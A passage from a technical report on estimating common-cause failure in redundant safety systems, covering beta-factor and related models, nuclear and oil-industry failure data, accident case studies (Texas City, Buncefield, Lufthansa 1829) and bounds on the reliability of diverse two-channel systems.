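With these records, the plain beta factor overestimates the failure probability of the one-out-of-three system by a factor of two, because half of the shared failures would have left one sensor working. Govardhan Rao and colleagues report the same tendency in practice. They find that the plain model suits pairs but predicts lower reliability than engineers observe in systems with more redundancy. For the two-out-of-three system, the model underestimates the failure probability, because a shared failure of any of the three pairs of sensors defeats the system.

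Analysts can estimate the alpha factors from a list of failures without knowing how many demands there were, but they still need p to turn the factors into probabilities. The nuclear records that Stott and colleagues describe do not contain the number of demands, so analysts infer it from the schedule of tests. If a plant tests all three channels together once a month, one test a month could reveal a hidden triple failure. If it tests a different channel every ten days, three tests a month could, because a test of any channel would expose the failure. Under the nuclear industry's procedure, the same number of triple failures over the same period therefore gives a probability a third as high when the tests are staggered. Stott and colleagues warn against applying generic factors from nuclear plants to spacecraft without examining this assumption. They also point out that deciding which failures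 shared a cause is a matter of judgement.

### Shocks

William Vesely's *binomial failure rate* model of 1977 describes how partial failures arise. Shocks, such as a voltage surge or a spell of extreme heat, strike the whole group at random times at a rate ν. Each channel then fails with probability s, independently of the others, so the number of channels a shock disables follows a binomial distribution. Channels also fail on their own between shocks.

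Rausand and Lundteigen work through an example with three channels tested once a year. Each channel fails on its own about once in 200,000 hours, a shock comes about once in 100,000 hours, and the probability s that a shock disables a given channel is 0.2. A shock therefore disables all three channels with probability 0.2³ = 0.008, and at least two with probability 0.104. A one-out-of-three system has an average unavailability of 0.00037, of which shocks contribute 0.00035. A two-out-of-three system has an average unavailability of 0.0065, of which shocks contribute 0.0046. A plain beta-factor model that treated every shock failure as common to all three channels would put the shared contribution at 0.0088 for both systems.

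In this model, each channel added to a one-out-of-N system makes failure by shock five times rarer, as it would if only demands of difficulty 0.2 mattered, so the benefit of redundancy has no fixed limit. The beta factor model's limit of 1/β follows from its assumption that a shared cause disables every channel, which is true of a severed common power cable but not of a heatwave.

Engineers need only three numbers for this model, however large the group, but one of them, the rate of shocks, is hard to estimate because nobody records a shock that disables nothing. In the example, about half of all shocks (0.8³) disable nothing, so a count of recorded shocks would miss them.

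A Norwegian method called PDS is a compromise between these models. Its developer, Per Hokstad, defined β as the probability that a particular second channel fails when one has failed, and β2 as the probability that a third fails when two have. PDS sets β2 to 0.5, based on expert judgement. Engineers multiply the shared term βp by a factor for the arrangement: 1 for one-out-of-two, 0.5 for one-out-of-three, 0.15 for one-out-of-six and 2 for two-out-of-three. With β = 0.1, the greatest possible improvement over one channel is tenfold for one-out-of-two, twentyfold for one-out-of-three and about 67-fold for one-out-of-six.

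### How engineers choose beta

All these models need data on shared failures, which are rare. A company that builds a new pair of sensors has no record of the two failing together. Engineers can instead take a value from similar equipment, ask experts or fill in a checklist.

The checklists are based on a distinction between a root cause, such as a wrong calibration procedure, and a coupling factor, the property that exposes several channels to it, such as having the same maintenance staff. Better components and a controlled environment reduce root causes, while physical separation and diversity reduce coupling. An early checklist, which Humphreys proposed in 1987, has eight items covering design, operation and the environment. Assessors grade each item from a to e, add up the corresponding scores and divide by 50,000 to get β, which ranges from 0.001 with the best grade on every item to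 0.30 with the worst. Improving the grade for similarity between the channels from worst to best lowers β by only about 0.035, compared with about 0.06 for the quality of the operating procedures.

The most influential checklist is in Part 6 of IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for the safety of electronic control equipment. Its 37 questions cover physical design (20), people and procedures (10), the environment (4) and the analysis of failures (3). Each "yes" earns points, and a higher total gives a lower β. Govardhan Rao (2026), in *Towards an Improved β-factor Estimation for Safety-Critical Railway Systems*, reproduces the questions on separation. For two sensors with their own electronics, separate circuit boards earn 4 points, while separate indoor cabinets and separately routed signal cables earn 3 each.

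Engineers can use a second, lower β for failures that the equipment detects by testing itself. A shared cause such as rising damp may reach one channel hours before the other, so frequent self-tests can raise the alarm while one channel still works. Some measures score higher on the checklist when such tests are in place.

Nine of the checklist's questions concern diversity, more than any other topic, and they carry a lot of weight. Govardhan Rao gives separate design teams and different technologies as examples. But the resulting beta factor always lies between 1% and 10% for sensors, and between 0.5% and 5% for the logic that processes their signals. An engineer who follows the checklist therefore cannot claim that a second sensor makes failure more than a hundred times rarer, however different it is from the first. The engineer may also assume that nine-tenths of failures are separate,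 even if the sensors earn no credit on the checklist.

The published edition of Part 6 dates from 2010. Voting on a third edition closed on 13 November 2026, but IEC (2026) still lists it as in development, and the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date. The new edition adds ways to estimate β for redundant parts on one circuit board and for complex semiconductors. The draft that IEC (2025) circulated for comment also has a table for adjusting β for more than two channels and a section on the binomial failure rate model.

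Rausand and Lundteigen find many of the questions, such as whether all components are "conservatively rated", ambiguous even for the people who designed the equipment. The standard does not explain its scores, and adding one or two recommended measures may leave β unchanged. Some industries deliberately avoid diversity because mixed equipment is more complex and maintenance staff make more mistakes with it.

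Govardhan Rao complains that the values are too high. The train maker Alstom, where Govardhan Rao has worked, found that they inflated its calculated failure rates and forced it to add safety measures that the real risk might not justify. This is hard to check because the railway industry lacks the failure data to estimate β directly. For some equipment, the values may instead be too low. The generators in Fleming's example had a β above the top of the checklist's range, and most of the range for which Bourne and colleagues had data also lies above it.

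The railway records do support a different criticism, that most of the checklist concerns design. Govardhan Rao examined safety events from 2020 to 2024 and found that most common-cause failures had operational causes. The proposed remedy is a list of 70 questions in ten groups, scaled by a maximum β of 10%, 20% or 30% according to the company's safety culture. Two companies with identical answers could then get β values of 4% and 12% if an assessor judged their safety cultures differently.

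### Stressful environments

In 1987, R. P. Hughes proposed a model of shared hardware failure that does not divide causes into shared and separate ones. In this model, a component's failure probability varies with the operating environment, which includes such things as maintenance policy. Within any one environment, components fail independently.

This is Eckhardt and Lee's reasoning, with environments in place of inputs, and Littlewood believes the two groups reached it separately. If a pump in an emergency cooling system fails with probability θ(e) in environment e, and p is the average of θ(e) over environments, two similar pumps fail together with probability p² + Var(θ).

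The earlier models are special cases of Hughes's model. In the beta-factor model, θ is 1 on a small share of demands, βp, and has a constant low value on the rest. In the binomial failure rate model, θ is s during a shock and low otherwise. When p is small, the probability that a second component fails after the first has failed is close to Var(θ)/p, which corresponds to β for a pair of components. Hughes's model therefore defines β without anyone having to decide which failures had a common cause.

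A pump that fails today may start tomorrow under the same conditions, whereas a program would fail again. Engineers often have enough records to estimate θ for pumps, though it is mostly theoretical for programs.

Littlewood shows how to measure the dependence between component failures, using invented data from Hughes on a system of four components. In 20 demands, there were two single failures, one double failure and one triple failure. Littlewood supposes that two of the components are of type A and two of type B, and treats each pattern of failures as a separate environment. The estimated probability that both components fail is 0.091 for a pair of type A, 0.076 for a pair of type B and 0.066 for a mixed pair. If failures were independent, the figure for the mixed pair would be 0.029. If a type A component fails, the other type A component also fails with probability 0.50, and a given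 type B component with probability 0.36. Littlewood admits that the classification of environments is unrealistic, but engineers who record the conditions of each demand could do the same calculation with real data.

### The program experiments on the same scale

The experiments with separately written programs also yield a β, because they counted joint failures directly. The table below gives this β, calculated from the published counts as the average rate at which two programs fail together divided by the average rate at which one fails.

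| Failures per million cases | One program | Two programs together | Second fails when the first has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch interceptor, students, 1986 | about 700 | about 13 | 0.02 |
| NASA navigation program | about 5,300 | about 140 | 0.03 |
| Hong Kong, same problem | about 1,400 | about 1 | 0.0007 |
| Launch interceptor, coding agents, 2026 | 387 | about 57 | 0.15 |

The figure for the agents' programs comes almost entirely from the 419 inputs on which 18 of the 48 programs failed. Those 18 form 153 of the 1,128 possible pairs, so a randomly chosen pair fails together, on average, on about 13.6% of the 419 inputs, or 57 of the million. The Hong Kong value is no higher than chance would produce. For van der Meulen's more reliable contest programs, β is about 0.01.

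A β of 0.02 for a pair of the 1986 student programs would fall in the lower part of the checklist's range for sensors. The β for a pair of the agents' programs is above that range, and adding a second program makes failure only about seven times rarer than with one alone.

A third program still helped in both cases, although a plain beta factor would predict almost no benefit. When two of the students' programs failed, a third also failed about one time in twelve, so a one-out-of-three arrangement would have failed on about one case in a million, compared with 13 for a pair. When two of the agents' programs failed, a third also failed with probability 0.35, so adding it would have reduced failures from 57 per million to about 20. Both probabilities are below the 0.5 that PDS assumes for a third channel.

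These averages combine pairs that behaved very differently. Most pairs of the agents' programs never failed together, while 121 pairs failed on exactly the same inputs and so had a β of 1. The β for a pair can also depend on which program comes first, unless the two are equally reliable. Version 20 of the 1986 programs failed whenever version 8 did, so it gave no protection against version 8's failures. Version 8 failed on only about a third of the cases where version 20 failed, so it would have protected against the rest.

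### What a single number leaves out

Two pressure sensors may share a pipe that can clog, a technician who can miscalibrate them and a room that can flood. A single β for all of these causes doesn't show which are likely or which the designer could remove. Rausand and Lundteigen model the known causes separately. In their example, the clogged pipe and the miscalibration are events with their own probabilities, and β covers only the causes that aren't modeled this way. Analysts then need to lower β, because a β estimated from all shared failures would count the separately modeled causes twice.

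A more serious question is whether β stays the same when the channels improve, as engineers assume when they multiply a new, lower p by an old β. Littlewood gives an argument for each side. The methods that make a channel more reliable may remove shared faults along with the rest, as a better-controlled environment would. But shared faults may be different in kind, and the same methods could then remove the other faults and leave the shared ones in place.

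Suppose each channel of a pair fails with probability p = 0.01 and β is 0.05, so that shared failures have a probability of 0.0005. Engineers then reduce p to 0.001 by removing only failures that affect one channel. Shared failures still have a probability of 0.0005, so β has risen to 0.5. An analyst who keeps β at 0.05 will calculate that the pair fails with probability 0.00005, a tenth of the true figure. The true figure is 0.0005, only slightly lower than the original 0.0006.

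Hughes's model shows when each side is right. If engineers make stressful conditions rarer, p and the variance fall in roughly the same proportion, and β hardly changes. If they make the components half as likely to fail in every environment, p halves and the variance falls to a quarter, so β halves. If they remove only the failures that occur under ordinary conditions, p falls but most of the variance remains, so β rises.

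Littlewood found little hard evidence on the question in 1996, but the program experiments provide some. Discarding the least reliable program from each launch interceptor collection improves the average reliability, but it raises β from 0.15 to 0.31 for the agents' programs and from about 0.02 to 0.03 for the students'. This favours Littlewood's more cautious assumption, that the proportion of shared failures grows as channels become more reliable, though the comparison is only suggestive because selecting better programs is not the same as improving them.

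Fleming defined β for identical channels with a single failure rate, but a shutdown system with a push-button and a speech recogniser has two failure rates. Rausand and Lundteigen describe a common remedy, using the geometric mean of the two rates, and caution that the result may be unrealistic when the rates differ greatly. If the button fails on one demand in 10,000 and the recogniser on one in ten, the geometric mean is 0.0032, and a β of 0.1 gives a shared failure probability of 0.00032. The pair would then fail three times as often as the button alone, which is impossible in a one-out-of-two system. With β = 0.1, the method gives this impossible result whenever one channel is more than a hundred times as reliable as the other. The two channels in such a pair must have different values of β, as versions 8 and 20 do.

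Software complicates the use of β further. Two sensors that run identical programs will share every failure that depends only on the input, so β is 1 for those failures, as it was for the guidance units of Ariane 5. β can be much lower for failures that also depend on a program's internal state. Tandem's paired computers survived 82% of software failures, which implies a β of about 0.18. When the programs differ, β also depends on the mix of demands, as does each program's own failure probability.

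The IEC's checklist avoids the problem by leaving software out. The draft of the new edition describes its method as covering "hardware-related" common-cause failures. Its introduction states that the probability of systematic failures, which include those from software faults, cannot in general be quantified, and the standard relies on rules for developing software instead. If an engineer uses the checklist to obtain a β of 0.02 for two sensors that run the same program, that figure does not account for the program's faults. The draft also sets no requirements concerning malicious action beyond the initial hazard analysis, and it refers readers to separate security standards.

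## What field records show about redundant and diverse sensors

The beta factors in standards and checklists rest largely on expert judgement. To check them, engineers need records of equipment that failed together in service, but these events are so rare that one country seldom has enough. Several countries began pooling their nuclear records in 1994. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency now runs the resulting International Common-Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE).

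### How the nuclear industry counts shared failures

An event enters the ICDE database if a shared cause impairs at least two similar components, even slightly, at about the same time. Analysts grade each component as working, incipiently impaired, degraded or completely failed. An event is *complete* if every redundant component fails completely, and *partial* if at least two, but not all, do.

*The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project* (Chatri, Azhar and colleagues, 2026) describes records from nine countries that operate nearly half of the world's reactors. The records cover 209,430 group-years, where a group is a set of similar components doing the same job in one system of one plant. They include 2,197 events, of which 267 were partial and 173 were complete, meaning that the group lost all its components. A group therefore has an event about once a century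 and a complete one about once in 1,200 years.

Complete failures usually result from something people did while designing or operating the equipment, and seldom from manufacturing defects. Chatri and colleagues regard this finding as the project's main correction to earlier views. Components in a group usually share a maintenance procedure, and often the same technicians, so one mistake can affect every component in the group.

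### Level sensors in nuclear plants

Level-measurement instruments are the components in the database that most resemble shutdown sensors. They trigger the reactor's protection system when the liquid in a vessel or tank is too high or too low. Most are pressure transmitters. Two thin pipes, called gauge lines, connect the transmitter to the tank at different heights, and the difference in pressure between them gives the level.

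The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Collection and Analysis of Common-Cause Failures of Level Measurement Components* (2008) examines 146 events from seven countries between 1983 and 2003. Six events (4%) were complete common-cause failures, and another 26 disabled at least two components but not all. In 104 events no component failed completely. Severity depended strongly on the type of fault, as seen in the most common kinds of transmitter fault and in three kinds of gauge-line fault.

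| What went wrong | Events | Events in which two or more components failed completely |
|---|---|---|
| Transmitters out of calibration | 83 | 2 |
| Technical defects in transmitters | 10 | 1 |
| Gauge lines not properly filled or vented | 6 | 5 |
| Gauge lines clogged | 4 | 4 |
| Valves left in the wrong position | 4 | 4 |

Calibration errors were common but mostly small, and technicians found them in routine tests or by noticing that two indicators disagreed. Faults in the pipes and valves were much rarer and nearly always disabled several instruments. These faults arose between the tank and the transmitter, so they would also have disabled a transmitter of a different make on the same pipes. They would not have affected an instrument that needs no gauge lines, such as an ultrasonic sensor.

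The records give no specific root cause for 49% of the events, but they are more informative about the coupling factor. It was related to maintenance or operation in 64% of events (most often a shared maintenance schedule), to hardware in 32%, and to the environment in 4%.

Routine testing found 61% of the events and monitoring by staff another 34%. Only one event was discovered because the plant actually needed the instruments. About a fifth of the faults had gone undetected for a year or more, and some for over four years. About half of these were minor calibration errors in equipment that technicians tested only once a year or less often.

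Most of the long-hidden faults had little or no effect on safety. A few could have mattered in an accident, and tests during normal operation could not reveal them. At some plants, builders had swapped the upper and lower gauge lines on tanks of emergency cooling water, so the instruments always reported a high level. The monthly test missed this because water covered both lines the whole time. Only a test done every six years, which emptied the tank, could expose the error. In another case, engineers replaced a set of level switches with a software-based system and made a mistake in the calibration calculation, so all the new switches would have tripped 0.55 metres too low.

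These counts do not translate directly into probabilities. Five of the six complete failures occurred in groups of two components, and the database has only one other event in a group of that size. That high proportion may reflect countries reporting minor drift in pairs less fully than complete failures. Reporting practices differed so much that some countries' most common type of event was absent from others' records, so the Nuclear Energy Agency declined to calculate how often particular faults occurred.

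The collection has since grown to 178 level-measurement events, 10 of them complete and 32 partial. Chatri and colleagues put the observation time at 11,620 group-years, which gives about one complete failure per 1,160 group-years, close to the average for all components. A newer category, digital instrumentation and control, has only ten events so far, five of them complete. Ten events are too few to estimate a rate, but the high share of complete failures fits what one would expect of identical software.

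### Beta measured in the oil and gas industry

The public ICDE reports do not give the number of independent level-sensor failures, which is needed to calculate a beta factor. The Norwegian research institute SINTEF collected data on both independent and common-cause failures at six oil and gas installations. In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications, covering three to four years at each site, with staff who knew the equipment. They concentrated on dangerous undetected failures, which stop a device from doing its safety job and are not revealed by its self-tests.

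| Sensors | Number installed | Dangerous undetected failures | Of these, in common-cause events | Suggested β | β in the 2013 industry handbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process transmitters (level, pressure, temperature, flow) | 1,746 | 112 | 32 | 15% | 6% |
| Gas detectors | 2,239 | 74 | 20 | 15% | 7% |
| Fire detectors | 5,921 | 65 | 19 | 15% | 7% |

The suggested values are more than twice those in the handbook and exceed 10%, the maximum for sensors in the IEC 61508 checklist. Under the plain beta-factor model, a second sensor can make failure up to 17 times rarer if β is 6%, but less than seven times rarer if β is 15%.

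Hauge and colleagues show for level transmitters how much the result depends on the method. The six sites had 346 of these, and 54 failed. Forty-one failed singly and 13 failed in three common-cause events, which involved nine, two and two transmitters. The simplest estimate is the share of failures that belonged to common-cause events:

β = 13/54 = 0.24.

This gives the event with nine failures a great deal of weight. A second method counts every common-cause event as a double failure, whatever its size:

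β = (2 × 3)/(41 + 2 × 3) = 0.13.

A third method estimates the probability that a particular second transmitter fails when one has failed. For this the analyst must know how many transmitters each cause could have reached, which the records do not state. Hauge and colleagues assumed groups of nine, the size of the largest event. Each failed transmitter then has eight neighbours, and the estimate is the number of neighbours that also failed divided by the number that could have:

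β = (9 × 8 + 2 × 1 + 2 × 1)/(8 × 54) = 76/432 = 0.18.

All three estimates exceed 10% because of the event with nine failures. Without it, the first two methods both give 4/45, or about 9%, which is within the standard's range. Common-cause failures were also very unevenly distributed, with some installations having none for certain types of equipment and others having an excessive share.

Hauge and colleagues counted simultaneous failures of similar sensors even if the sensors belonged to different safety functions, which could make β too high for a redundant pair. They left out failures that shared a cause but appeared in successive test intervals, which could make it too low. Their conclusion that earlier reliability calculations may have been too optimistic is reasonable, but 15% is an average over uneven and fairly scarce data. The PDS Forum's *PDS Data Handbook* (2021) updates the beta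 factors of the 2013 edition using much more operating experience.

### Unlike sensors that measure the same thing

All of these figures concern similar components. A designer who pairs a float switch with an ultrasonic gauge needs to know how often the two fail together. Neither the ICDE reports nor SINTEF's estimates give that rate, and there are no good data on it.

One reason is how analysts collect the data. The ICDE's rules for level measurement normally place transmitters of different kinds in different groups, even on the same tank, though analysts may combine them if they explain why. If one cause disables both kinds, the rules call for two separate records. SINTEF likewise looked for shared causes only within an equipment group.

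The usual calculation methods make the same division. O'Connor and Mosleh, in *Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment*, note that under the alpha-factor model analysts can form common-cause groups only from like components. A calculation that follows this rule assigns two unlike sensors no shared failures unless the analyst adds a specific cause, such as a common power supply. That zero comes from the grouping rule, not from observations of unlike sensors.

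Other methods give unlike components a smaller β rather than no β. In a 1987 model, one of twenty that Govardhan Rao and colleagues reviewed, an expert chooses β based partly on how diverse the components are, without needing historical failure data. The reasoning is plausible, since different designs should not share a design fault, but it does not establish how much smaller β should be.

O'Connor and Mosleh propose reducing the estimated share of failures with a shared cause one type of cause at a time. In their example, two pumps share a maintenance team and a room but have different installation procedures. The analyst estimates how often each type of cause spreads from one pump to another and leaves out the types they do not share. If the pumps had everything in common, shared causes would account for 4% of failure events. Different installation procedures reduce this only to 3.9%, because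 most of the shared failures in the example come from maintenance and the environment. The numbers are invented and both components are pumps, but the same calculation would apply to two different types of sensor on one tank. Their different designs would remove some shared causes, but the sensors would still have the same technicians, weather and liquid.

The nearest thing to field evidence is the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Collection and Analysis of Intersystem Common-Cause Failure Events* (2022), a study of failures that crossed from one safety system to another. Analysts searched about 1,800 ICDE events for words such as "multiple" and "other system", because the database had no field for such cases. The search, together with events that member countries supplied, produced 25 cases. In 11 of them, a single cause had clearly affected more than one system at about the same time. The rest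 were slower, were only possible cases, or were confined to separate groups within one system.

Three of the 25 were complete failures, out of 162 complete failures in the whole database. The Nuclear Energy Agency expresses this as an intersystem β of about 0.02. This means that when a common cause has disabled a whole group, something similar affects another system about one time in fifty. It is not the share of a single component's failures. The figure may be too low, because a keyword search misses events described in other words. It may also be too high, because in one of the three cases only one system actually failed.

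It also isn't a β for diverse equipment, since different systems often contain similar parts. Most of the 25 events involved components of identical or similar design, and diversity would have prevented some of them. One type of circuit breaker, used in several systems, bounced when it closed and tripped the pumps it supplied. Two sets of emergency diesel generators had the same badly installed part in their air intakes. The analysts suggested diverse designs as a remedy in both cases, but none of the 25 records lists diversity among the plants' corrective actions.

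Diversity would have done little to prevent the three complete failures. A large school of fish blocked the cooling-water intakes of two reactors. An incorrect maintenance procedure let air into the pumps of two systems. Faulty modifications to the start logic of one system stopped the pumps of another from starting. According to the study, components of different design can also contain the same smaller parts, such as breakers. Two groups of level instruments lost their signals because of a poor contact in a voltage feed they shared.

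The ICDE has recently opened a separate category for failures that affect different types of component. It contains nine events, none of them complete or partial, and most involve power supplies, diesel generators or pipes that connect systems. Chatri and colleagues expect to use these events to estimate probabilities only when there are more of them.

Hauge and colleagues write that a second measuring principle is valuable for level sensors when the density or composition of the liquid varies, because sensors that all use the same principle may then be inaccurate together. Pressure transmitters behave more consistently under different conditions, so diversity adds less. With more types of device, technicians also work on each type less often and know it less well. An accident at an American refinery involved both a change in density and poor maintenance.

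### Three cases in which several sensors failed

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a 170-foot distillation tower while restarting it. Liquid escaped through the relief system, the vapour exploded, and 15 people died. The US Chemical Safety Board found that three different devices had failed to show how full the tower was.

The first device was a level transmitter that covered only about the bottom nine feet. It worked by buoyancy, and technicians had calibrated it with outdated data on the liquid's density. Once it was fully submerged, its reading depended on the liquid's density and fell as the liquid warmed. The control room therefore saw a level below nine feet and falling when the true level was about 158 feet. The second device, a separate high-level switch, failed to set off an alarm. The third was a sight glass, a window for checking the level by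 eye, and it was too dirty to read.

The shared cause was maintenance. Managers had let equipment run until it failed, and supervisors went ahead with the start-up although staff had already reported faults in the transmitter and the sight glass. The devices differed widely in design, and each had a different defect. Diverse designs can keep one defect from disabling every sensor, but separate defects still accumulate when nobody repairs them. Even a working sensor might not have saved the tower. The transmitter's high-level alarm sounded early in the filling, but the operators carried on because they routinely filled the tower above that point during start-ups.

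At the Buncefield fuel depot in England, petrol overflowed from a storage tank on 11 December 2005. The vapour exploded and injured more than 40 people. British investigators found that the tank's gauge had stuck about three hours earlier and showed a constant level while the tank filled. The control room had several high-level alarms for the tank, but they all took their signal from this gauge, so they were useless.

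A separate switch should have shut off the flow when the petrol reached a higher level. It did not work, because it needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the working position. Nobody had fitted the padlock, because the supplier had not made its purpose clear to the contractor that installed the switch or to the depot's operators.

The gauge and the switch worked on different principles and had unrelated defects, but they shared a maintenance contractor and a site management that tolerated the gauge sticking 14 times in just over three months. A gauge that keeps failing makes it more likely that the switch will be needed, so a designer who multiplies two failure probabilities from a catalogue will underestimate the risk even if neither defect caused the other. The difference in design kept the gauge's fault from spreading to the switch, as intended, but the installation error had already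 disabled the switch.

Weather was the shared cause of failure on Lufthansa flight 1829, from Bilbao to Munich, on 5 November 2014. The Airbus A321 had three vanes that measured its angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. Too large an angle causes a stall, so the flight computers push the nose down when they calculate that a stall is near. They compare the readings from the three vanes and ignore any that differs from the other two.

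Germany's air accident investigators found that two of the vanes had frozen in position during the climb, at nearly the same angle. The third still worked, but the computers rejected its readings because they differed from those of the other two. As the aircraft gained speed, the computers began to treat the frozen vanes' angle as dangerous and lowered the nose against the pilots' commands. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the pilots stabilised it. They later switched off one of the units supplying the computers with air data, which disabled the automatic protection, and landed safely.

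This was a common-mode failure in the strict sense, because one cause made two sensors give the same wrong answer. Voting made it worse, since the aircraft would have been better off following the third vane alone. The sensors had no real difference in design. All three were vanes exposed to the same cold, wet air, and a vane of another make might have frozen less readily but would still have been exposed. The aircraft's inertial instruments, which sit inside the fuselage and measure its pitch and its path through the air, can give an approximate angle of attack that ice on the vanes does not affect. Checking the vanes against that estimate could have shown which two were wrong.

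## What reliability can be claimed for a diverse pair

A designer who pairs a float switch with an ultrasonic gauge has no record of how often the two fail together, but someone still has to decide whether the pair is safe enough. In nuclear power and aviation, an assessor, often working for a regulator, must set an upper limit on the system's failure probability and defend it with evidence. The assessor cannot multiply the channels' failure probabilities, because that assumes they fail independently.

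### What holds without any assumption

A one-out-of-two pair fails only when both channels fail, so it cannot fail more often than either of them. However the failures are related,

0 ≤ P(both fail) ≤ the smaller of pA and pB,

where pA and pB are the two channels' probabilities of failure on demand. If each channel fails on one demand in 1,000, the pair may fail just as often, or never. Independence would put the figure at one in a million. Popov, Povyakalo and colleagues (2014), in *Software diversity as a measure for reducing development risk*, regard that as one arbitrary point in the range and argue that assessors should care about the pair's actual failure probability, whether or not it matches independence.

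A two-out-of-three vote has no such guarantee. The vote fails only when at least two channels fail at once, so its probability of failure can be as high as half the sum of the three channels' failure probabilities, or 1.5p if each channel fails with probability p. The shutdown programs written by methods A, B and C reach this limit, since each missed two kinds of command and their vote missed three.

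Any claim stronger than "no worse than the better channel" needs evidence about joint failures.

### How far testing can go

The most direct evidence comes from running the complete pair on realistic demands and counting the failures. A system with failure probability p survives n separate demands with probability (1 − p)^n. For 95% confidence that p is below a target t, the test must be long enough that a system with p = t would pass only 5% of the time, which takes about 3/t demands. To support a claim of 1 in 10,000 at this confidence, the pair must therefore handle about 30,000 demands without a failure. For 99% confidence, *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives 46,000 in its table for assessors.

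The rule works for dependent channels too, because the test counts failures of the pair. If an assessor somehow knew that the channels failed independently, they could show that the pair fails on fewer than one demand in 10,000 by showing that each channel fails on fewer than one in 100, which takes about 300 demands per channel. The assumption of independence therefore replaces more than 29,000 tests.

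Ladkin and Littlewood say the rule applies only if testers detect every failure and the demands in future service have the same distribution as those in the test. They give the example of software with a maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. A test record may contain every ordinary input in the right proportions and still omit that combination, and a new user who occasionally sends it will see failures that could not be predicted from the record. In another case, developers assured assessors that their software did not depend on satellite positioning signals, but it soon stopped working properly when the assessors switched on a jammer.

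Running the tests for a software shutdown sensor is easy. At one second per command, 30,000 commands take a little over eight hours. Finding out how operators will phrase a stop command in an emergency is much harder, and a test of 30,000 short messages would not reveal the network program's failures on long ones.

Aircraft controls have a different problem, which is that the reliability they require is too high to confirm by testing. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) describes this problem. A typical requirement is a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight, or about ten billion hours between failures on average. Testers running 10,000 copies of the system around the clock would wait an average of about 114 years to see one failure.

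Designers hoped to avoid this by multiplying. Suppose that three versions each fail once in a million runs, that the system runs once a second, and that the versions vote. If their failures are independent, the vote fails with probability 3 × 10⁻¹² per run, or about 10⁻⁸ per hour. Butler and Finelli show what happens without that assumption by splitting the joint failure probability of each pair into two parts:

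P(both fail) = p1p2 + [P(both fail) − p1p2].

The bracketed term is zero if the two versions fail independently. Otherwise it adds directly to the system's failure probability, without being multiplied by another small number. To claim one failure in a billion, the engineers would have to show that this term is about that small, which takes as much testing as testing the complete system directly would.

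Two versions can get through a long test without failing together even if their failures are not independent. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours and both fail together once in ten million hours. Testers who ran the system for 100 years would see each version fail about nine times but would have about a 92% chance of seeing no joint failure. They might conclude that the versions fail independently and claim a failure rate about 300 times lower than the true one. Butler and Finelli therefore conclude that experiments can refute independence among unreliable programs but cannot establish it among very reliable ones.

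They also reject replacing independence with a better model of joint failure. Such a model would have to predict the brackets from quantities that engineers can measure, and checking those predictions at very low failure rates would again take far too much testing. Their argument concerns systems that run many times a second. They calculate that 16 days of testing could verify a system that receives one input a month, if each test took a tenth of a second.

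IEC 61508, the standard that contains the beta-factor checklist, recommends statistical testing. But according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, Part 7 of the standard acknowledges that it is very difficult to demonstrate extremely high reliability this way.

### A channel that may be perfect

Multiplication becomes valid again if one channel is simple enough that it may have no design faults. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) developed this argument from the difficulty of assessing the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England. Its primary protection system contains about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim it was free of faults. The secondary system is hard-wired and does much less. Either system can shut down the reactor.

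In the shutdown example, channel A is the network program, which fails on a demand with probability pA, and channel B is the push-button and its relay. Littlewood and Rushby call B *perfect* if its design will never cause a critical failure, and *imperfect* if it would fail on at least one demand. Let pB now be the probability that B is imperfect.

The pair fails only if both channels fail, which cannot happen if B is perfect. If B is imperfect, Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, that it fails whenever A does. Therefore

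P(pair fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = pA × pB.

The multiplication is valid because B's design is either perfect or imperfect before a demand arrives, so A's failure on that demand does not change the probability that B is imperfect. With two ordinary channels, A's failure suggests that the demand is hard, which makes B more likely to fail on it too. But B is imperfect if there is any demand on which it would fail, so the difficulty of this particular demand is irrelevant.

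With pA = 0.001 and pB = 0.01, the pair fails with probability at most 0.00001, or one in 100,000. B's 0.01 is a much stronger claim than a failure probability of 0.01, because it means there is a 99% chance that the button's design will never fail. A button that misses one press in 100 is certainly imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby's calculation leaves out physical failures, such as worn-out buttons and relays, so an engineer would have to add them.

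The figure of one in 100,000 is an average over two possibilities. There is a 0.99 probability that the design of the pair never fails, and a 0.01 probability that it can fail, in which case the pair may be no better than the network program alone. The chance of any failure over 100,000 demands is therefore at most about 1%. Treating the figure as an ordinary failure rate would give a chance of 63%.

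The formula is of little use when both channels are complex. Of the 27 student programs of 1986, 21 failed at least once in a million cases, so a program from that collection has a probability of at least 0.78 of being imperfect. Pairing one with an average program gives a bound of about 550 failures per million cases. Pairs actually failed about 13 times per million, so the bound holds but is too pessimistic by a factor of about forty.

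Littlewood and Rushby expect the evidence for perfection to come from a very simple design, testing, and computer-checked proofs that the program meets its critical requirements. A single failure in the final tests invalidates the claim of perfection, and the developers must replace the whole channel. Littlewood and Rushby consider probabilities of imperfection between 0.01 and 0.0001 credible but admit that nobody has experience assessing them.

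### Doubts about both channels

The proof treats pA and pB as known numbers. In practice they are estimates, and doubts about one may be connected to doubts about the other. If the network program fails in testing, an assessor may wonder whether the developers misunderstood what the system must do, and so doubt the push-button too.

A small doubt of this kind can overwhelm the product. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 99% chance that everyone understood the requirements, in which case pA is 0.0005 and pB is 0.005. If they did not, pA is 0.05 and pB is 0.5. The averages are still almost exactly 0.001 and 0.01, and their product is still about 0.00001. But the pair's expected failure probability is

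0.99 × 0.0005 × 0.005 + 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.5 ≈ 0.00025,

which is 25 times higher.

Littlewood and Rushby handle this by adding a term C, the probability that some fault common to both channels exists. They assume that both channels are then certain to fail, so the limit becomes roughly

C + pA × pB.

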